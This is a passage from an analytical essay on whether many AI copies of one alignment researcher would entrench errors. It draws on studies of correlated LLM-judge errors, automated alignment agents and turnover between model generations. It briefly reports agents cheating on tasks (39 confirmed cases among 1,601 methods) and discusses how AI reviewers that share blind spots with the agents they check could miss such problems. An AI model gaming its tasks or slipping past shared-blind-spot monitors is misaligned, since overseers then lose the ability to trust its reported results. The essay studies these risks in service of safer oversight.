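Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected under independence.

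The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of questions and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent, so the other eight judges added almost no accuracy. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge was more accurate than the panel. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent of the first set.

Hard questions explain only a small part of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions that humans had found about equally difficult, the average correlation fell to 0.06. This test doesn't account for questions that are hard for AI systems but easy for people, where AI judges may share the most blind spots.

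Three other studies from 2026 also found that large panels were worth only a few independent judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* used the same kind of task as Kohli, *SynthAVE* tested judges on product data for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had judges choose the better of two answers.

| Study | Panel | Independent judges it was worth |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 2.2 to 2.5 |
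| *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* | 32 models | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 models | 3.5 |

The first two studies drew on the same collection of questions, so they are not fully independent. Human judges share errors too, though apparently fewer. Kohli's figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across the three sets of questions. That comparison favours humans because the majority human answer was treated as correct, so a model that avoided a mistake most people made would be marked wrong.

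*SynthAVE* gives the best indication of how similarly judges from related models behave. The average correlation was 0.34 between judges from different model families and 0.53 between judges from the same family. At those rates, 1,000 judges would be equivalent to 2.9 independent judges if they came from different families and 1.9 if they came from the same one. Identical copies should be more alike than members of a family, so 1,000 copies would probably be equivalent to fewer than 1.9. However, unlike Kohli's panel, the *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its judges, so even a few independent opinions can help.

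More variety can also make up for less individual skill. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, panels became more accurate when some of the six best judges were replaced by judges ranked between 15th and 32nd, because the strongest models largely duplicated each other. A laboratory that filled its review panel with copies of its best researcher would be giving up variety for individual skill.

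### Do AI tools narrow research?

Shared tools may also affect which questions scientists study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao et al., 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But as a group, they studied a narrower range of topics, moving towards areas with plenty of data, and their papers led to less follow-on work.

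Scientists who adopt AI may already have been more productive or better funded, so these ratios don't measure how much AI helped them. This kind of selection could also explain part of the narrowing, if researchers in data-rich fields were the first to find AI useful. Still, a tool that needs data plausibly draws researchers towards subjects that have it, even if no one blocks work on other subjects.

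By contrast, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and more cited. They were more likely to combine existing knowledge in new ways and to introduce new objects of study. The two results are compatible, because a hundred papers that each apply deep learning to a different protein could all be novel while leaving fewer researchers in the rest of biology.

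### How much research AI systems now do

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research and development its Claude models do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. The company based these figures on internal records, including Slack messages.

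About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Each week, an automated system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review, and humans see about 50 of them. If the reviewing systems tend to miss the same problems as the agents, the scale of this review offers little protection.

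Another Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), shows how varied the ideas of such agents are when they do alignment research. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when the users are wrong). The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on standard benchmarks and shared the results on a forum.

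The agent teams' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems for which humans had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent team's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Across the ten problems, the agents proposed 1,601 methods, most of them variations on a few approaches. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones.

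To measure variety more finely, Chen and colleagues sorted the methods for each problem into seven to ten families and calculated the Shannon entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of methods in family i. H is zero if every method belongs to one family and reaches its maximum when all families are equally common. On average, it stayed near half of the maximum and drifted down slightly. With eight families the maximum is 3 bits, so half of it is 1.5 bits, equivalent to using about 2.8 families equally.

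The lack of variety did little visible harm. Teams that explored more widely did not do better, and starting agents from different human ideas did not help. When Chen and colleagues required more novel methods, benchmark results were as good or better. In separate simulated conversations, the new method worked much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. An AI judge rated the human ideas no more novel than the agents' winning methods. But average novelty doesn't measure variety, and 28 people with unoriginal ideas can still try more approaches between them than one system would.

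An earlier Anthropic study suggested the opposite. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 try to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. When the agents chose their own approaches, they soon concentrated on a few. A second team, whose agents each started from a different direction, remained more varied, improved faster and achieved a better final result. The difference could partly be luck, because the study compared only one team of each kind. The second team also began with a literature survey, which may have supplied good starting points that the first team lacked.

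In both studies, agents could quickly test an idea against a score. Simulations of Zollman's model suggest that early agreement does little harm under these conditions, because misleading results are rare. Much of alignment research has no such score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automating this research could produce systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to cause harm. Developers could then be confident that an unsafe system was safe. If the agents doing and checking the research were all copies of one system, adding more of them would do little to prevent this.

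Even the August study relied on Claude Opus 4.8 to review code that other copies of Claude Opus 4.8 had written. The reviewer confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. That count is too low if the reviewer and the copies that wrote the code shared a blind spot.

### Do successors inherit the same errors?

Developers replace their AI models far more often than a field replaces its leading scientists. Anthropic's second study of automated researchers used a newer model than its first, though both date from 2026. No company has a secure lead. On the site Arena, people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 there and OpenAI's had 1,481, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). Under the standard rating formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's only about 53 per cent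 of the time.

This is a good reason to doubt that any one AI system would dominate research for decades. But in the one-line model of a changing field, turnover sped up acceptance of a new theory only when newcomers were more receptive than the people they replaced. If new AI models repeat the errors of old ones, replacing models every few months may change very little.

A model built directly on another keeps most of that model's errors. Kim and colleagues compared a Llama model that can process images with the text-only Llama model it was probably built on. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. Retraining a model with a different random seed produces more varied errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different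 models. By the formula, two such judges are worth about 1.5 independent judges, and two different models are worth about 1.6.

Developers can also train a new model on an older one's answers. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, above the smaller models' 79.2 per cent. When trained on correct labels instead, the larger models reached 86.3 per cent.

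Goel and colleagues then looked at questions that the teacher got wrong but the larger model got right after training on correct labels. When the larger model learned from the teacher instead, it got 71.9 per cent of these questions right. Not all of the 28.1 per cent it missed were inherited errors, because two training runs on the same correct labels would also differ somewhat. Models improved more when their teachers made different mistakes from their own, so a laboratory that trains each model only on its closest relatives may miss some of the possible improvement.

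*RoPoLL* (2026) offers weaker evidence of inheritance. It reports that the scores of 13 AI judges had an average correlation of 0.71 on a dataset labelled by GPT-4, but 0.49 on two datasets labelled by humans. The paper attributes the difference to the judges having learned similar standards. But the correlation would also be higher on the first dataset if its answers varied more in quality.

Older models may soon routinely help train their successors. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the best result had closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect alignment score, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The data behind the best result consisted of about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, which should limit how much of the older model's opinions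 they pass on, though its judgement about which examples to include could still carry over.

These studies suggest that new models repeat some of their predecessors' errors and correct others, although none of the studies follows a particular error through several generations of leading models. How many errors a new model repeats depends partly on how developers train it. Developers who want better answers have a reason to remove inherited errors. But if they want a model to imitate one trusted researcher, they may consider a successor a worse copy when it no longer shares that researcher's mistaken beliefs.

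## What a copied lead researcher who never dies would change in alignment research

Alignment research is a small field, which is one reason to want copies of its best people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worldwide work full-time on technical AI safety. If a laboratory could build an AI system that did the work of one leading researcher, it could run more copies than there are people in the field.

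### Proposals to imitate researchers

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote essays about training AI systems to do what a chosen person would do. A system that maximises a score may find a harmful way to raise it, and he hoped imitation could avoid some of the problems with maximisation. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he judged imitation most suitable for very powerful systems, because they can copy a person successfully. But he expected real systems to be very powerful in some respects and worse than people in others.

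Christiano asked in *Against mimicry* what a system would do if it could not exactly copy the person it was imitating. If it were imitating a mathematician but couldn't find proofs as she does, it might learn to write text that merely looks like her proofs. Developers could reward it for resembling her as closely as possible, but then it would be maximising a score again.

A copy of one person is also only as skilled as that person, so Christiano wanted to combine imitation with bootstrapping. In one version, the person works on a problem with several copies as assistants, developers train a new system to imitate the whole team, and copies of that system become the assistants for the next round. The same person's judgement, including any mistaken convictions, would guide every round.

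Other writers have made similar suggestions. A contributor to the discussion thread *Just Imitate Humans?* considered using imitations of people to speed up progress in philosophy, but worried that people, and therefore their imitations, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Working alongside thousands of copies of oneself would be unusual. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* describes a hypothetical model, about a thousand times the size of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, that could fill in for today's top alignment researchers.

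Brain emulation would copy a person more literally. Developers would scan the person's brain and run a detailed simulation of it on a computer. According to a strategy update from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think people should first enhance human intelligence, perhaps through brain emulation, and leave alignment to the smarter people this produces.

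Most of the debate about AI systems that imitate people is about whether they could cause a catastrophe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced system of this kind could cause human extinction. If Cohen and Hutter are right, laboratories have more reason to build such systems. But a copied researcher that poses no such risk could still hold back a field by being wrong about an important question for fifty years.

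### Today's digital twins

No publicly known AI system imitates a named alignment researcher and does research in that person's place. The nearest example is for teaching. Yeni Şafak's *Dutch professor with cancer creates AI twin to lecture after death* reports that Jan Rotmans, who studies how societies become sustainable, is having a studio build a digital twin from his books, papers and recorded lectures. The first version is due by the end of 2026. Rotmans accepts that it may say things he would not endorse.

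Some professors at Harvard Business School already use AI versions of themselves in courses and office hours, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double*. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying a BBC report, describes digital twins of the 50 staff at Bloor Research, a technology consultancy. One analyst there retired in stages while his twin took over part of his workload. These systems mostly answer questions from existing material rather than propose and test new ideas.

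A Columbia University study suggests that current language-model twins of people capture little of what makes each person different from others. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that about 1,800 people answered more than 500 questions each, and the researchers gave each person's answers to a language model to create a twin. On 164 new measures, the twins scored 0.748 for agreement with the real people. A model given only 14 basic facts about each person scored 0.746, and one given no information about them scored 0.734.

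The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 measures, and on some tests the twins were more knowledgeable and rational than the people they were meant to imitate. A copy of an alignment researcher built this way would probably be the underlying model with a little of her outlook added. Copies of two researchers who disagree might therefore agree with each other. But a lifetime of papers, notes and conversations contains far more information than 500 survey answers, so better copies may be possible.

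### Writing on copies, long lives and entrenchment

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) used standard economics to work out what an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", might look like if developers could copy them cheaply and run them at different speeds. He expected most ems to be near the age of peak productivity, which he put at 50 or more, and to be copies of a small number of exceptionally able people.

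Hanson argued that each em would eventually have to retire because minds, like other complex systems, become inflexible as they adapt to a particular environment, and it could no longer compete with younger ems. In his book he estimates that this would happen after a few centuries of the em's own experience, and in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* he estimates perhaps one century. At a thousand times human speed, which he considers typical, a century of experience takes about five weeks.

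Retirement in this economy would therefore be frequent, but it need not bring in new views, because a younger em could be a copy of the same person from an earlier point in life. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan and expects clans to discourage their members from arguing with each other. He also expects favouritism within clans to make professional experts less reliable, but he thinks competition would produce work teams with varied sources of information and styles of thinking. These are theoretical predictions about a technology that does not exist, so they are possibilities to check and not evidence about how copies behave.

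Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make it possible to preserve a set of values, and institutions that pursue them, for millions of years. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes one way an institution's founders could do this. They could write a constitution, give an AI system the power to enforce it and store copies of the system in several places. They could later reload the original system to check whether its successors had drifted from the initial goals.

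A laboratory could use the same method on a copied researcher, with the original checking whether later copies still reasoned properly. If a later copy had changed its mind for good reasons, the original might report that as a fault. But experiments can contradict a scientific theory in a way they can't contradict a value, so a theory should be harder to preserve forever, especially if the experiments are good.

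Writers on human life extension have debated a similar question. The Conversation's *The rich are pouring millions into life extension research* warns that very long lives would force societies to have fewer children, would slow generational turnover and could lead to stagnation. *Against immortality?* makes the same point about science, citing the adage that science advances one funeral at a time, though it grants that the adage is sometimes an exaggeration. The Roots of Progress' *How curing aging could help progress* takes the worry seriously but replies that longer lives would mean more people to do research.

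Fight Aging!'s *Opposing the Argument that Increased Longevity Will Slow Progress* (2013) makes the more relevant reply that opinions, fashions and leaders already change much faster than people die. The quick acceptance of plate tectonics supports this. But people who live to 150 would still differ from each other. A thousand copies of one researcher would add far more labour than a thousand long-lived people, but far less variety of opinion.

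### What the studies of star deaths suggest

Outsiders published more of a subfield's highly cited papers after its star died. If the star had been a copied researcher, they would never have had that opportunity. Non-collaborators' papers also rose mainly after the deaths of stars who died before age 61. A copy made of a researcher at 50 and kept in that state would never reach the older group, and outsiders could not plan on its retirement. But the difference between the age groups could be due to chance, so it is only modest evidence.

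Each star's subfields covered only a few research problems, so a biologist who did not want to compete with Ira Herskowitz on how yeast forms spores could study something else in yeast. A lead researcher with thousands of copies could work on every question in alignment at once, so an outsider who wanted to avoid competing with the copies would have to leave the field.

Outsiders may have stayed away from a star's area because the star's laboratory was already doing the work well. They lost little by going elsewhere as long as there were other good problems nearby. If copies of one lead researcher took up all of those problems, the field would lose the outsiders' ideas even if nobody had treated them unfairly. That loss might be worth accepting if the copies were much better at the work, but it would be hard to notice, because nobody would see the papers that the outsiders didn't write.

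The copies would also be the leader's closest collaborators. They would review papers, allocate computing time and decide which results to follow up. The evidence that human collaborators keep outsiders away after a star dies is weak. But hardly any of the 452 stars had formal power over grants, so the study can't show what happens when one person's judgement decides most grants. AI judges have been found to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, which is more direct evidence of a problem. If the first copy to read an unorthodox proposal gave it a low score, a second copy would give it the same score.

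Human researchers might also adapt to the copies. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests that researchers who train systems by imitation tend to concentrate on tasks the available systems can do, using methods those systems can imitate. If the copies were good at running experiments on small models but poor at developing new concepts, the researcher they imitate might gradually run more of those experiments, and later copies would learn from that work.

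### A hundred newcomers among 30,000 copies

If 100 newcomers join a field of 500 people, they make up 17 per cent of the enlarged field. Anthropic's main internal platform has about 30,000 AI agents at work. If that many copies of one researcher joined the field at the same time as the 100 newcomers, the newcomers would make up only 0.3 per cent. For newcomers to make up 17 per cent again, 6,100 would have to join, which is about ten times the number of people who now work on technical AI safety.

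The difference matters most when somebody judges the newcomers' work. The table shows what happens if three reviewers, chosen at random from the whole field, assess each paper.

| Members of the field besides the 100 newcomers | Newcomers' share | Chance that at least one reviewer is a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people | 17% | 42% |
| 500 people and 30,000 copies | 0.3% | 1% |
| 500 people and 30,000 copies that share one place | 17% | 42% |

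In the second row, 94 per cent of papers would have three copies of the same researcher as reviewers. Because copies share errors, their agreement would be weak evidence of a paper's quality.

The last row shows that the rules cause this problem and could be changed to avoid it. If a field treated all the copies as one reviewer, the newcomers would have nearly the same influence as before. But this rule would cover only formal review. The copies would still write most of the papers, and a student learning the prevailing views in the field would mostly read their work.

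### The case for a copied researcher

Most of the scientists in the Darwin and plate tectonics cases changed their minds, so Planck's principle describes their behavior poorly. A good copy of such a scientist should be equally open to evidence. On this view, copies in a field would change their minds for the same reasons people do, and the lack of deaths would hardly matter.

This argument is strong where the evidence is clear, but copies would tend to convert together. Suppose each year brings one argument with a 10 per cent chance of persuading a researcher. After ten years, about 65 per cent of independent researchers would have converted. If copies all reacted identically, there would be a 65 per cent chance that every copy had converted and a 35 per cent chance that none had. The average is the same, but about 10 per cent of the independent researchers would have started working on the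 new theory in the first year, and their results might have persuaded the others sooner. Real copies would differ somewhat in what they had read, so they would fall between these extremes.

A copy might also lack the personal reasons that make people resist new ideas. It has no job to lose, so it could support a theory while doing so was still risky, as the senior earth scientists in Messeri's study did. A copy that will work for another century also has good reason to spend a year learning a new method, unlike people near retirement, who Diamond argues have little time to benefit from one.

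However, an imitation is meant to do what the person would do. If she defends her early papers because her reputation depends on them, an accurate copy will defend them too, even though it has no reputation at stake. Developers could try to remove the defensiveness and keep the skill, but they would have to know which of her convictions were defensive. AI judges' bias towards similar models would also remain.

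Developers can also restart a copy from an earlier state, which is impossible with a human researcher. Hanson thinks that ems could afford to save a backup at least every five minutes of their own time. If long experience makes a mind inflexible, restarting it from an early enough backup would restore its flexibility.

But a restart also brings back the original's beliefs. In the one-line model of a changing field, suppose that the original rejected a correct theory, that 3 per cent of the copies that reject it convert each year, and that the laboratory restarts a fifth of all copies each year. Acceptance would then settle at about 11 per cent, whereas without restarts it would keep rising and pass 50 per cent. If restarted copies read the newer evidence before starting work and half of them then accepted the theory, acceptance would settle at about 55 per cent. A schedule of restarts therefore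 helps only if fresh copies are easier to persuade than the ones they replace, and nobody has tested whether they are.

The best argument for a copied researcher is that the field would keep her skill. Losing a leading scientist did lasting harm to coauthors and departments, and probably reduced the total output of the scientist's subfields. A good copy would avoid these losses, and thousands of copies could advise far more people than one scientist could.

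On the existing evidence, this benefit could easily be larger than the harm from keeping outsiders away, since non-collaborators added few papers after each death. However, that evidence comes from a science in which other stars worked in nearby areas and experiments could expose many mistakes. A small field led by copies would have fewer other stars and fewer experiments that could expose mistakes.

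### How alignment research has changed course so far

MIRI, one of the oldest organisations in the field, has changed direction repeatedly without a death prompting it. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to what became the alignment problem. According to MIRI, it focused on building communities of interested people from about 2006 to 2012, then turned in 2013 to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and act.

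In 2017 MIRI began a new programme that relied more on engineering. Soares wrote in December 2020 that it had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it now put policy, communications and technical governance ahead of technical alignment research. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt the most advanced AI development.

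These changes of mind came from people who had invested a great deal in their earlier plans, so they count against the idea that dominant figures always cling to their plans. There was some turnover, with Malo Bourgon becoming chief executive at about the time of the latest change, but Yudkowsky was there throughout and changed his own mind.

MIRI has changed its strategy more than anything else since 2003. It has become more convinced that alignment is extremely difficult, and it considers most work in the field irrelevant to the central problems. In a comment on the strategy update, one reader objected that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to those problems, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The reader compared them to nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought must carry light, because they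 took absolute rest for granted. If the comparison is fair, MIRI's pessimism partly reflects how few starting points people have tried, and copying any one of these researchers would not add a new starting point.

Even this small group disagreed more than a set of copies might. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, dissented in the strategy update itself and argued for keeping a substantial focus on research. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI researchers gave a median of 9 years until human-level AI, as defined on a forecasting site, but one of them expected it to take 52 years.

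The field as a whole has changed mainly by growing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 300 technical staff in 2022 and 600 in 2025. If both estimates are right, at least half of the 2025 staff had joined in the previous three years, and they could have shifted the field's average opinion by up to 50 percentage points without anyone changing their mind. The real share of newcomers may be lower, because the 2025 count includes organisations that the 2022 count missed. One reader of the analysis thought it might still be missing a third to a half of the field.

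In its list of organisations, those founded in 2021 or later employ 78 per cent of the technical staff. Groups listed under agent foundations employ 8 people, and those under interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, employ 122. These figures are rough because the list puts each organisation in a single category, but they suggest that newcomers mostly took up other subjects and left MIRI's early programme to a handful of people. A field that grows like this can change direction even if its founders never do. Thirty thousand copies would prevent such a change, because human newcomers would make up a negligible share of the field.

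### Are the tests strong enough to change minds?

Whether copies would change their minds depends mainly on how clearly experiments can show that they are wrong. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, a better theory can lose when the evidence is weak simply because it starts with too few supporters. A lead researcher with thousands of copies could determine how much support each theory starts with before anyone had run a decisive experiment.

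Alignment research has good tests for some questions. If a researcher thinks a training method will stop a small model from flattering its users, someone can train the model and count the flattering answers. A stubborn lead researcher who was wrong would soon lose that argument, and copies could run the test faster. Researchers can't yet test the most important question this way, which is whether a method that works on today's models will still work on a system that understands the test and is more capable than the people running it.

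MIRI's history shows how little such tests have influenced some of the field's biggest decisions. MIRI explained its latest change by citing its declining hope for technical solutions, the unexpected abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the public's willingness to take extinction seriously. It did not cite an experiment that had settled whether a particular approach to alignment works. Another reader of the strategy update worried that the next few years might bring "fake progress that most people can't distinguish from real progress". If people can't tell the two apart, copies trained on their judgements may not be able to either.

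A copied leader is probably a small danger in the parts of alignment research with clear measures of success, and a larger one where researchers still rely on argument. Unfortunately, a lead researcher's judgement is also most valuable where there are no clear measures, so a laboratory would most want to use the copies there.

### What could do the work of a death

A laboratory could try to give outsiders the opportunity that a lead researcher's death would provide, without losing that researcher's skill. Nobody has tested the following measures on copies, and each is an inference from findings about people or from models.

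One option is to give copies of a lead researcher a fixed term on each topic. Announcing the end date would matter as much as the departure. The number of papers by non-collaborators rose more after long illnesses than after sudden deaths, perhaps because outsiders could prepare, though the difference could be due to chance. A term would achieve nothing if the laboratory immediately started a new copy on the same topic, so all copies would have to stay away for long enough that an outsider could expect to finish a project.

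The laboratory could retire a copy from publishing, reviewing and allocating resources but still let it answer questions from anyone who asked. Among immunologists who died, those who had often been thanked for advice and criticism were the ones whose coauthors lost most. A retired copy that still gave advice would therefore preserve much of what coauthors lose when a scientist dies, although people might defer to it anyway.

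Reserving money and computing time for outsiders might do more. Papers by non-collaborators increased most after the deaths of well-funded stars. The reserve should be a percentage of the total, because a fixed amount would become trivial as the number of copies grew. People who had not worked with the copies should decide who receives it, because the copies would probably choose the outsiders who thought most like them.

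The laboratory could also imitate several researchers who disagree. Variety of opinion helped in March's simulation. It also helped, in a single comparison, among AI agents that Wen and colleagues started from different research directions. But imitations of different people can be more alike than the people are, as happened with the Columbia twins, so the laboratory would need to check that the copies still disagreed on the questions that divide the originals.

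Copies would also allow an experiment that is impossible with human stars. A laboratory could withdraw the copies from a randomly chosen half of its topics, then see whether more outsiders took them up. The copies could also stop reviewing but continue research on some topics, and stop research but continue reviewing on others. If outsiders arrived when the reviewing stopped, they had probably been expecting unfair treatment, but if they arrived only when the research stopped, they had more likely been avoiding the competition. The main obstacle is the small size of the field. The study of the 452 stars needed thousands of subfields to detect its effect, and 600 researchers may not produce enough papers to reveal an effect of similar size.
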